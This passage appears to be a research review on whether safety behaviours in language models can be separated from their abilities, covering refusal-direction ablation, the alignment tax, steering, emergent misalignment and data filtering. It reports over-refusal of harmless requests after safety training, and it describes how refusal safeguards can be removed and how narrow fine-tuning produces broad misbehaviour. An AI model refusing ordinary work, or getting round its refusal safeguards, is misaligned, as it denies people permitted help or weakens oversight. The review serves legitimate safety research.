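Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on by copying part of the model's activation from one request to the other in pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. In OLMo, copying 16 moral directions produced 66 per cent of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the full effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend mainly on a narrower signal that a request is harmful. In Llama, the figures were 79 and 85 per cent, so refusal drew on much the same moral content as judgement did. The experiments were small. The one on OLMo used 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for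 one comparison of the two effects included zero difference.

In Llama, a safety disposition and an ability are fairly clearly entangled. A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain the contrast with OLMo, because both models have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Differences in training are a more plausible cause.

OLMo's refusal direction is also among the 10% of directions along which its activations vary least. Reblitz-Richardson calls this a spare channel. If it is, training put refusal where it interferes with little else. But a direction with little variation may still be in use, since later layers can respond strongly to a small signal.

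### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied weights instead of directions in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They tried to remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers, not its tendency to refuse. The ICML 2026 abstract is titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*.

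Researchers removed the weights that harmful answers depended on most, sparing those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This required removing only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even in models whose refusal mechanism the researchers had also disabled. Those models often produced incoherent text instead. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. Removing randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

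General test scores mostly held up, but the models became worse at following instructions, partly because they refused too much. The damage was clearest for harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3 per cent to 70.1 per cent. Two larger Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but often apologised first. The shared-content view predicts this pattern of damage, which ordinary benchmarks largely did not detect.

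Factual knowledge was much harder to separate. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights most important for answering trivia questions, harmful answers declined roughly in step with trivia scores. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a useful harmful answer needs facts, while a trivia answer needs nothing specific to harm. Trivia also covers every subject, and a narrow field like virology might be easier to isolate. Still, the contrast shows that their method doesn't make every ability look separable.

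Training affected how compact the harmful-answer mechanism was. The researchers could reduce harmful answers by 92 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by only 48 per cent in the version without chat training, while losing at most five points of trivia accuracy. They also followed OLMo-3-7B through its training, this time disabling refusal as well and allowing a ten-point loss. They could reduce harmful answers by 39 per cent after the model was trained on example conversations and by 94 per cent after it was trained on preferences between answers. The number of dimensions and neurons stayed the same, so training can make a mechanism more separable without adding capacity.

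Separation also seemed to depend on model size. Among chat versions of Qwen2.5, Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in the 7-billion-parameter model, but with significant side effects, and they did so most cleanly in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The capacity view predicts this, but larger models may also learn more from the same safety training.

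The harmful-answer weights are only part of the mechanism, since a model left with only those weights can't produce coherent text. The claim that the mechanism is "unified" has also weakened. The ICML abstract used it to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. In the fuller paper, removing the harmful-answer weights doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, and the researchers treat the two problems as distinct.

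*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes an arrangement similar to the refusal gate. Early layers detect that a request is harmful, and a small set of neurons in the final layer determines whether the model answers or refuses.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) is less favourable to separation. It compares the weight changes produced by helpful and harmful fine-tuning and finds that their main directions overlap strongly, with no subspace specific to safety. Filtering out the part of these changes that affects safety also suppressed general learning. This is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' result, because a few tens of thousands of important weights could easily go unnoticed among the largest changes to a whole model. But it suggests that even if a trained model's safeguard is compact, the training that creates or weakens it may affect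 much more of the network.

### What cheap removal leaves open

To refuse a request, a model has to recognise the harm, connect it to a refusal and produce the words. Disrupting one of these steps is enough to stop the refusal. Removing knowledge, by contrast, requires blocking every way the model can reach it, including working it out again from other facts. A broad body of knowledge may also occupy hundreds of dimensions instead of one, and removing it would then damage other features far more.

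The models that Orgad and colleagues edited could no longer readily produce harmful answers, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the answers, although some only looked like harmful answers and had no usable content. The edit had disrupted the models' use of their knowledge but left much of it in place. Neither this result nor the ease of removing refusal shows that knowledge of dangerous biology would be equally easy to remove.

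These studies don't show that other safety dispositions, such as honesty, are as separable as refusal. None of their tests measures honesty well. TruthfulQA comes closest, and it is the one on which scores consistently fell when Arditi and colleagues removed refusal. Orgad and colleagues found that removing refusal made models worse at explaining why requests were harmful. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B attributed the harm in a request about pirated software to the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software". That came from a version of the edit that removed far more weights than their own method, so some of the damage may come from removing so many weights.

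A safeguard that can be removed without lowering general ability may still have lowered it when it was added. Suppose refusal training lowers a model's test score from 80 to 77, and removing the refusal direction leaves it at 77. Comparing scores before and after the removal would miss the three points lost in training. Similarly, training on example conversations rotated OLMo's moral directions by about 40 degrees, and they stayed rotated after Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal. That training taught the model much besides refusal, so the rotation can't be counted as an effect of safety training. Measuring how much safety training reduces ability would require a second model trained the same way but without the safety examples.

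## What it costs to add a safety disposition

To measure the alignment tax, researchers have to compare a model before and after safety training. A drop in test scores may come from crowded dimensions, but it can also have simpler causes, such as the model learning to reason too briefly or refuse too often.

### The angle between safety and ability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines the tax geometrically. Take a single layer, and let v be the direction, of length 1, in which activations must move to make the model safer. Let c be the direction, also of length 1, in which they must move to improve some ability fastest. Safety training shifts the activations by δ. It usually also penalises the model for straying from its original predictions, which Young simplifies to a limit B, the budget, on the length of δ. The changes in safety and capability are

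ΔS = v · δ

ΔC = c · δ

If α is the angle between v and c, the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If the ability must not change (ΔC = 0), the shift has to be perpendicular to c, and only the part of v perpendicular to c can contribute to safety. That part has length sin α, so the safety gain is B sin α. The gain is the full budget B at 90 degrees, 0.5B at 30 degrees, and 0.17B at 10 degrees.

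Young's tax rate, τ, is the share of the safety direction that lies in the capability subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the capability directions. For one ability, τ is cos² α, which is 0, 75 and 97 per cent at these three angles. For several abilities, the gain available without changing any of them is B√(1 − τ).

The tax rate doesn't show whether making a model safer raises or lowers its capability. At an angle of zero, the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so making the model safer also makes it more capable. Young nevertheless describes a small angle as the hard case, in which any gain in safety reduces capability, though he allows elsewhere for capability gains as a "negative tax". Under the formula, safety gains reduce capability most at angles near 180 degrees. If a developer uses the whole budget B to move straight towards safety, capability rises by 0.98B at 10 degrees and falls by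 0.98B at 170 degrees, although the tax rate is 97 per cent in both cases. A high rate therefore means that safety and an ability are hard to change separately, which is a problem only when improving one worsens the other.

The loss of ability can be noticeable even when the rate is low, because the loss depends on the cosine and the rate on its square. If the cosine is −0.1, the rate is only 1 per cent, but moving straight towards safety lowers the ability by a tenth of the budget. A shift perpendicular to c avoids this loss and still achieves 99.5 per cent of the safety gain. In this geometry, much of the tax depends on how carefully the developer trains the model.

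### What a wider layer would change

Suppose the model's abilities occupy k of a layer's m dimensions and the safety direction has no particular relation to them. Young shows that the expected tax rate is then k/m. A random feature loses the same share of its signal when an edit removes k dimensions. If the abilities occupy 400 of 4,096 dimensions, the expected tax rate is about 10 per cent and the tax-free gain is 0.95B. If they occupy half the layer, the tax-free gain is 0.71B.

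Doubling the layer's width halves the rate only if the model's abilities still occupy the same number of dimensions. If they expand to fill the same fraction of the wider layer, the rate doesn't change. If the capacity view is right about how crowded the layer is, the features behind those abilities span all of it, so the rate is 100 per cent and any shift affects at least one ability.

The rate for a whole layer is a poor guide to the loss of any one ability, which is usually smaller. In the same layer, the cosine between the safety direction and a random ability is typically about 1/64, so moving straight towards safety would change that ability by less than 2 per cent of the budget. About half of such changes would be improvements.

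Young splits the tax rate into two terms, one for the shared-content view and one for the capacity view. The first comes from overlap that remains at any width because the tasks have something in common. For example, persuasive and manipulative writing both require a model of what the reader believes. The second comes from packing and shrinks as the layer gets wider. Young suggests separating the two by measuring each task's tax rate in progressively wider models. If the rate levels off above zero, the remainder is due to shared content.

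Young proposes this experiment but doesn't run it. The theory also assumes that safety is a direction, that the shift is small, and that one average shift can represent what happens on every input. Young notes that several earlier results fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, because other theories with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them too.

### Small models paid, large ones didn't

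The first systematic measurements seemed to support the capacity view. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models to give answers that people prefer. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). After training, the small models scored lower on a wide variety of tests, losses that Bai and colleagues call severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions without worked examples and did as well as before when the prompt included a few.

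Scarce capacity would produce this pattern, since a small model has less room. But the training rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this training improved programming in models already trained on code by making them better at following instructions. The same improvement could have raised the large models' other scores and hidden a loss caused by the harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues did find a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, though larger models handled it better.

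### Reasoning models

The loss of capability from safety training has reappeared in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on two versions of a set of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version put a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and the other used long reasoning from a dataset called SafeChain. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

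| Model | Reasoning in the safety examples | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Short | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1 | Long | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Short | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Long | 55.6% → 54.5% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO | Short | 49.5% → 34.9% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO | Long | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

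The average accuracy of s1.1 on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent with the short examples, below the Qwen model's score before reasoning training. With the long examples, it fell to 56.3 per cent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning trade off against each other, but their results fit that description only loosely. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy without becoming any safer, while DeepSeek's model became somewhat safer and lost one point. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the difference, since the three models have the same width. Huang and colleagues suspect that the long examples did little harm to DeepSeek's model because they resembled its own output, having been written by a related DeepSeek model.

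The short examples may do so much damage because they teach the model to reason briefly about everything. After seeing 1,000 examples with only a few words of reasoning before the answer, a model could start reasoning briefly about physics too. Training it on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning would show how much of the loss has to do with safety. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, however, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

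More recently, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety-training methods on three DeepSeek reasoning models of different sizes, using each model's average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. All the methods use reinforcement learning except STAR-1, which trains on example answers.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
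| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

Every method lowered the average score more at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, although the larger model has a residual stream more than twice as wide. This is the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found and of what we would expect if limited capacity caused the loss. The differences are small enough to treat with caution. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the average by about 0.7 points, and the smallest model had less ability to lose. But these figures give no evidence that a lack of capacity determines the size of the loss.

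### Training that avoids the abilities

If careless training causes part of the tax, developers should be able to reduce it without enlarging the model. They have tried restricting how much the weights can change, keeping changes away from the activations that matter for other tasks, and removing only the part of each change that does harm.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) with safe answers and no examples of other tasks. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns an added low-rank matrix, which responds to only a few directions of its input. They then repeated the training with every weight free to change.

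| Model | Measure | Before | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Successful jailbreaks | 40.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| | General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.4% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| | Mathematics | 71.2% | 60.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Successful jailbreaks | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| | General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.5% | 9.3% | 53.5% |
| | Mathematics | 45.8% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Successful jailbreaks | 56.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
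| | General knowledge (MMLU) | 56.8% | 6.3% | 53.4% |
| | Mathematics | 10.0% | 0.4% | 12.6% |

Llama scored 9.3 per cent on general knowledge, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Lost knowledge alone would only lower the score to about the level of guessing, so the model must have been doing something other than answering. Mou and colleagues found on inspection that such models often refuse harmless instructions, and Llama could still program almost as well as before. The largest loss in the table therefore looks like far too much refusal rather than lost knowledge.

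LoRA avoided most of these losses in networks of the same width, so crowding didn't make them unavoidable. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the LoRA update being largely perpendicular to the directions that the original weights use most. When they used LoRA to teach code or finance, the update was less perpendicular to those directions and the losses were larger. That supports the separable-safeguards view, because safety was easier to add than an ordinary skill. Young calculates that a rank-8 update in 4,096 dimensions should affect only 8/4,096, or 0.2 per cent, of a randomly placed ability. But a low-rank update may also be smaller, and LoRA left more jailbreaks working in Qwen and Mistral.

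LoRA continued to limit the loss of capability through repeated training. When Mou and colleagues added new kinds of jailbreak in three rounds, LoRA reduced successful attacks on Llama from 18.3 to 1.5 per cent, and general knowledge scores fell by less than a point. Changing all the weights with a gentler training method, based on preferences between answers, lowered those scores by ten points by the third round, with eight of the points lost in that round.

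Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, confine the update explicitly. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and collect the activations entering each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. They then allow only weight changes ΔW for which

ΔW K = 0

so that those examples produce the same outputs as before. Ronchetti's filter for unlearning relies on the same idea. In Qwen2.5-7B, safety training of this kind cut successful attacks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent and left accuracy on school mathematics at about 82 per cent. Another method reached the same 0.5 per cent and lowered mathematics to 57.9. One model can evidently pay very different prices for the same safety.

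The largest loss under this method was in following instructions, where Llama-3-8B's score fell from 96.2 to 93.2. Its scores on school mathematics and coding rose slightly. Young, however, interprets the few larger losses as cases where mathematics and coding overlap with safety.

The method also gives the most direct sign in these experiments that room is limited. Ordinary text uses almost every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as free if general tasks use it less than some threshold. When they raised the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe, because fewer free directions remained for the safety update. A stricter threshold had the same effect. Safety and ability compete for directions here, though mildly at the settings Niu and colleagues chose. Both of their models are about the same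 size, so it is unknown whether the competition eases in a wider model.

Sun and colleagues compare two gradients at each step, g_s for the safety examples and g_r for reasoning examples. If the two agree, they leave the safety gradient alone. If g_s · g_r is negative, they replace it with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

which no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. Unlike a rule that forbids any effect on ability, this one permits safety updates that happen to help. It guarantees no harm only for infinitesimal steps, and real steps can still do some damage that accumulates.

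According to the paper, the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and the averages in the earlier table nearly support this. The average for the 7-billion-parameter model hides a drop from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The method also trains on mathematics and code alongside safety, which may raise some scores enough to offset losses from the safety training. Without the gradient correction, the same model scored 2.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 1.2 lower on LiveCodeBench, so the correction helps but explains only part of the result.

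After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model also refused more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Its refusal rate on these prompts rose from 4.7 per cent to 47.7 per cent, or to 22.3 per cent if the training included harmless examples of this kind. Tests of mathematics and coding don't measure these refusals.

### Safety that later training wears away

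Training a model to reason better can also make it less safe. A small gradient step that improves either safety or reasoning changes the other by an amount proportional to g_s · g_r, the dot product of their gradients. If this product is negative at a given point in training, each kind of training undoes some of the other.

Huang and colleagues observed this before they did any safety training of their own. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of harmful questions. After reasoning training, the figure was 60.4 per cent for s1.1, 50.7 for DeepSeek's model and 29.5 for LIMO. Their GPQA scores rose by 18, 15 and 9 points, in the same order. With three models, the matching order could easily be a coincidence, and the models differ in their training data as well as in how much they learned.

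Safety can erode even when a model isn't learning a demanding new skill. Siu and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety makes a model less fair, more prone to toxic language and less safe in general. The small size of safety datasets, discussed in the third section, could explain this whatever the network's capacity. Reasoning training may also bypass refusal without overwriting it, because the model no longer starts with its answer.

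The erosion of safety is therefore weak evidence of crowding. The evidence would be stronger if a wide model kept more of its safety than a narrow one after both were trained on the same safety data and then the same reasoning data.

### Side effects of steering

Steering changes a disposition without training, so its side effects can't come from overwritten weights. Siu and colleagues measured these side effects for five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, then remove that direction from the activations. One of these two also shifts the activations towards a reference value. A third method subtracts average activations for pairs of multiple-choice answers and adds the result to the model's activations. The last two add the direction along which contrasting activations vary most, and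 one of them does this at several layers in succession.

They used these methods to remove refusal and to reduce two kinds of false statement and two kinds of social bias, then tested other behaviors on 18 datasets. They didn't try to increase refusal, because adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse everything. Their refusal results are therefore about removing a safeguard, and only the work on false statements and bias resembles adding a disposition.

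Steering changed general reasoning by less than 2 per cent on average, whichever behaviour was targeted. The side effects were mainly on social behaviour, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and on moral and political judgement. Social behaviour worsened by up to 76 per cent, and removing refusal worsened judgements of everyday morality by up to 26 per cent. Steering against false statements shifted political answers by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. In Llama, steering the model to stick to the facts in its prompt also made it more biased and easier to jailbreak.

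Reasoning stayed stable partly because, for each method, Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, steering became more effective against refusal and false statements, but the side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that seemed to call for it reduced these side effects but didn't eliminate them.

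Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a "candidate hypothesis" for these side effects and say that their experiments don't establish it. They also consider that each method may pick up variation unrelated to its target, which would cause side effects even if every feature had its own dimension. The results favour different explanations for different side effects. If directions overlapped at random, side effects should appear in reasoning about as often as in flattery. Instead, they cluster in other social and moral behaviour, which suggests shared content. Political answers shift left in one model and right in another, which looks much more like an accident of the particular model or estimated direction.

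Their comparison of sizes covers only Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all three, removing refusal affected social behaviour most, and the methods ranked similarly. The typical overlap forced by packing should be about a third smaller in the largest model than in the smallest. The stable pattern suggests that width doesn't determine which behaviours degrade, but it doesn't show whether they degrade less in wider models.

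Because so much of the damage is to other safety behaviour, a developer may have to balance several dispositions. Young shows that two safety aims can look more compatible once an ability is held fixed, if improving that ability would help one aim and hurt the other. Holding the ability fixed only rules out options, however, so it can't make larger gains possible. For example, if the two aims are perpendicular and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the ability, the largest equal gain on both is 0.71B, whether or not the ability is held fixed.

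### Misbehaviour that spreads

Emergent misalignment is the mirror image of adding a safety disposition. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain it by the distance between features. If training on insecure code shifts an activation by a·d, where d is the direction for insecure code and a is the size of the shift, the readout of a toxic feature with direction d_j changes by

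a (d_j · d)

To test this, they fine-tuned five models on insecure code and asked each one eight open questions, such as what it would wish for. Another model judged the answers. None of the models gave a misaligned answer before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Gemma-2 2B gave 97 misaligned answers, including a wish for the ability to manipulate the concept of "being evil". They then used sparse autoencoders to pick the 100 features most associated with insecure code and the 100 most associated with toxic text, and measured how close the two groups were. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other group was 0.21, compared with 0.05 for secure code.

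Scarcity alone wouldn't produce a value as high as 0.21. Gemma-2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the nearest of 100 random directions in that space would have a cosine of about 0.05, just what they found for secure code. Something in the training data must have brought insecure code and toxicity together. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that people discuss bad coding practices in forums where they also swear at each other. (Part of the figure could be an artefact, since any feature that made both lists would count as a neighbour with a cosine of 1.)

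In the filtering experiment from the third section, which used a mixture of secure and insecure code, the filter reduced Gemma-2 2B's misaligned answers from 87 to 57, while removing a random half of the examples reduced them only to 84. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 62 to 27 with the filter and to 53 with random removal. The filter does not seem to have worked just by removing insecure code, because the model was very slightly better at predicting such code after filtering than after random removal. But having a language model screen the examples for danger, without access to the geometry, worked almost as well as the filter, leaving the 2B model with 59 misaligned answers.

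Other results fit the explanation less well. Fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers, over half as many as insecure code did, even though the secure-code features were no closer to toxic features than expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B had the closest insecure-code and toxic features of the five models, with a cosine similarity of 0.30, but gave only 35 misaligned answers, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave 81 with a similarity of 0.17.

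The formula requires only that the directions be close, whatever the reason. They might still be close because capacity is scarce, since features that occur together had close directions in the toy networks only when it was. The three Gemma models allow a rough check of this explanation.

| Gemma 2 model | Dimensions | Cosine between insecure and toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after wrong health advice |
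|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2,304 | 0.21 | 97 | 297 |
| 9B | 3,584 | 0.17 | 63 | 546 |
| 27B | 4,608 | 0.14 | 6 | 22 |

The cosine falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the width, as it would if packing caused the overlap. This is some evidence for the capacity view, although it comes from three models that differ in many ways besides width. The misbehaviour doesn't follow the same curve. From the 9B to the 27B model, the cosine falls by a fifth, while the misaligned answers fall by at least nine tenths. After wrong health advice, the 9B model behaved considerably worse than the narrower 2B model. Greater width may separate these features somewhat, but something else seems to determine how badly the model behaves.

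Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They haven't yet changed the distance between the insecure and toxic features in one model to see whether the misbehaviour changes too.

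## Whether more capacity or different training keeps them apart

If limited capacity forces hazardous and benign knowledge to overlap, a network of the same size shouldn't be able to keep them apart without losing something. Researchers have tried to separate them by controlling which weights each text can change, and by leaving hazardous texts out of training. Both methods work fairly well at a fixed size. The evidence on enlarging the network is harder to interpret, because a larger network also learns more.

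### Choosing where a network learns

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) limits which weights each kind of text can change. The network still processes each text with all its neurons active. When training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, the method multiplies the signal at chosen points by a number that depends on the kind of text. Multiplying by 1 leaves the signal as it was, and multiplying by 0 stops the text from changing any weights through that path.

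To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers and then train the network from scratch. On chosen words in forget-set texts, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that most of the learning happens in the added neurons. Finally, they delete the added neurons and train briefly on other texts to repair the damage from the deletion.

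Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, used existing neurons instead of added ones. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text, because nothing in training had kept the model from using the same neurons for both. After 32 training steps on web text and up to 20 on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous texts but only 0.03 above it on web text, so much of the separation appeared only after this retraining.

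*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) addresses this problem by also training the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject to be removed, and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Label on the text | Reserved part while the network reads it | Weights the text can change |
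|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | On | Reserved weights only |
| Benign | Off | All other weights |
| None | On | All weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method separates weights but not necessarily directions. The reserved neurons write to the same residual stream as all the others, so a virus direction may still overlap with a football direction. If it does, ablating the virus direction also removes the part of the football signal that lies along it, whichever neurons wrote it. Deleting the neurons that write the virus signal removes only what they wrote, so the football signal stays intact if separate weights produce it, even when the two directions overlap.

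### Texts without labels

Developers can't label every hazardous text in a training set. Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved part can absorb the knowledge in texts that developers miss. Labelled texts first create useful features there, and those features then help the network predict related unlabelled texts. This leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from, so most of the new knowledge also collects in the reserved part. The reserved part must be active for unlabelled texts for this to happen. Cloud and colleagues saw no such effect in DEMix, an older design that sends each text through only one of several separate modules.

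Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

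Absorption can also draw in more than the developer intended. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida" were also among those most closely aligned with that dimension, although the network had many others available. The shared-content view predicts this. Neurons reserved for dangerous viruses might also absorb some vaccine research.

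### What separation costs

Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained models of the same size, some without the biology articles and others also without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

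They express each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5 per cent means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5 per cent less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leaving out biology articles | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out all four subjects | About 95% | 67% | −15% |

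The figures are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on other articles. A 5 per cent penalty on general knowledge is small for removing nearly all the biology. The capacity view predicts some penalty, since the network has 1.6 per cent fewer neurons. But the rest of the network also stops learning from labelled biology articles, including their grammar and general facts, and that would reduce performance somewhat at any width.

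The 38 per cent penalty on neighbouring subjects is more serious. Missing biology articles can't explain most of it, because leaving them out caused a penalty of only 7 per cent. Articles on medicine also contain biology, and absorption may have moved some of this biology into the reserved neurons, along with medical knowledge that depends on it. Shilov and colleagues regard the result as a good compromise, because their method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss on neighbouring subjects.

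The table doesn't show that the masked model already had an 85 per cent compute penalty on biology before the deletion, so it had never learned the subject well. (The most separated models in the earlier unlearning experiment used the same kind of masking and may also have had less biology to lose.) A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles change the token vectors and the MLP blocks' output weights. Its penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after, so it learned biology much better but lost somewhat less of it. Because this version changed both the number of reserved neurons and the access to shared weights, it doesn't show whether the masked model learned biology poorly because it had too few neurons for the subject or because it couldn't use enough knowledge from other subjects.

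The knowledge that masking removes is fairly hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 92 million after masking, and 85 to 92 million for the filtered models. RMU had left most of the knowledge in the weights, whereas the masked model had to learn it about as slowly as models that had barely seen it.

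In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with small modules beside the main MLP block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, but updated the main network only half the time. Deleting a module left a model much like one never trained on that subject, with little loss of general ability.

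When half the training texts had no label, the modules worked much better than filtering. Roland and colleagues found that the reduced model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through its training. With filtering, it was 85 per cent, because the model had learned from the unlabelled texts that the filter missed. However, the modules add parameters to the network, whereas Shilov and colleagues reserved existing neurons. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that a network doesn't need extra capacity to separate a subject.

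*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts masking to mixture-of-experts models. It freezes the shared weights and trains the original experts only on general text and a removable set of experts only on hazardous text. The paper argues that hazardous knowledge in the original experts will decay once hazardous text no longer reinforces it. This should work for facts that help predict only hazardous text, but general text would keep reinforcing any that also help predict it.

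### Leaving the data out

Filtering removes hazardous texts before training, so the model never learns what they contain. It also gives researchers a useful comparison model of the same size and design, which lacks the hazardous knowledge without having been edited to remove it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of those in the main training set. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

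In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing scores 25, and scores on harmless tests didn't drop significantly. This is weak evidence of separability, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model kept two thirds of that margin. Stricter filtering mainly reduced performance on benign chemistry and biology.

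Some of that damage may come from discarding harmless sentences along with harmful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did. In the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens cut medical ability to the level an ordinary model reaches with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores on more distant subjects didn't fall noticeably.

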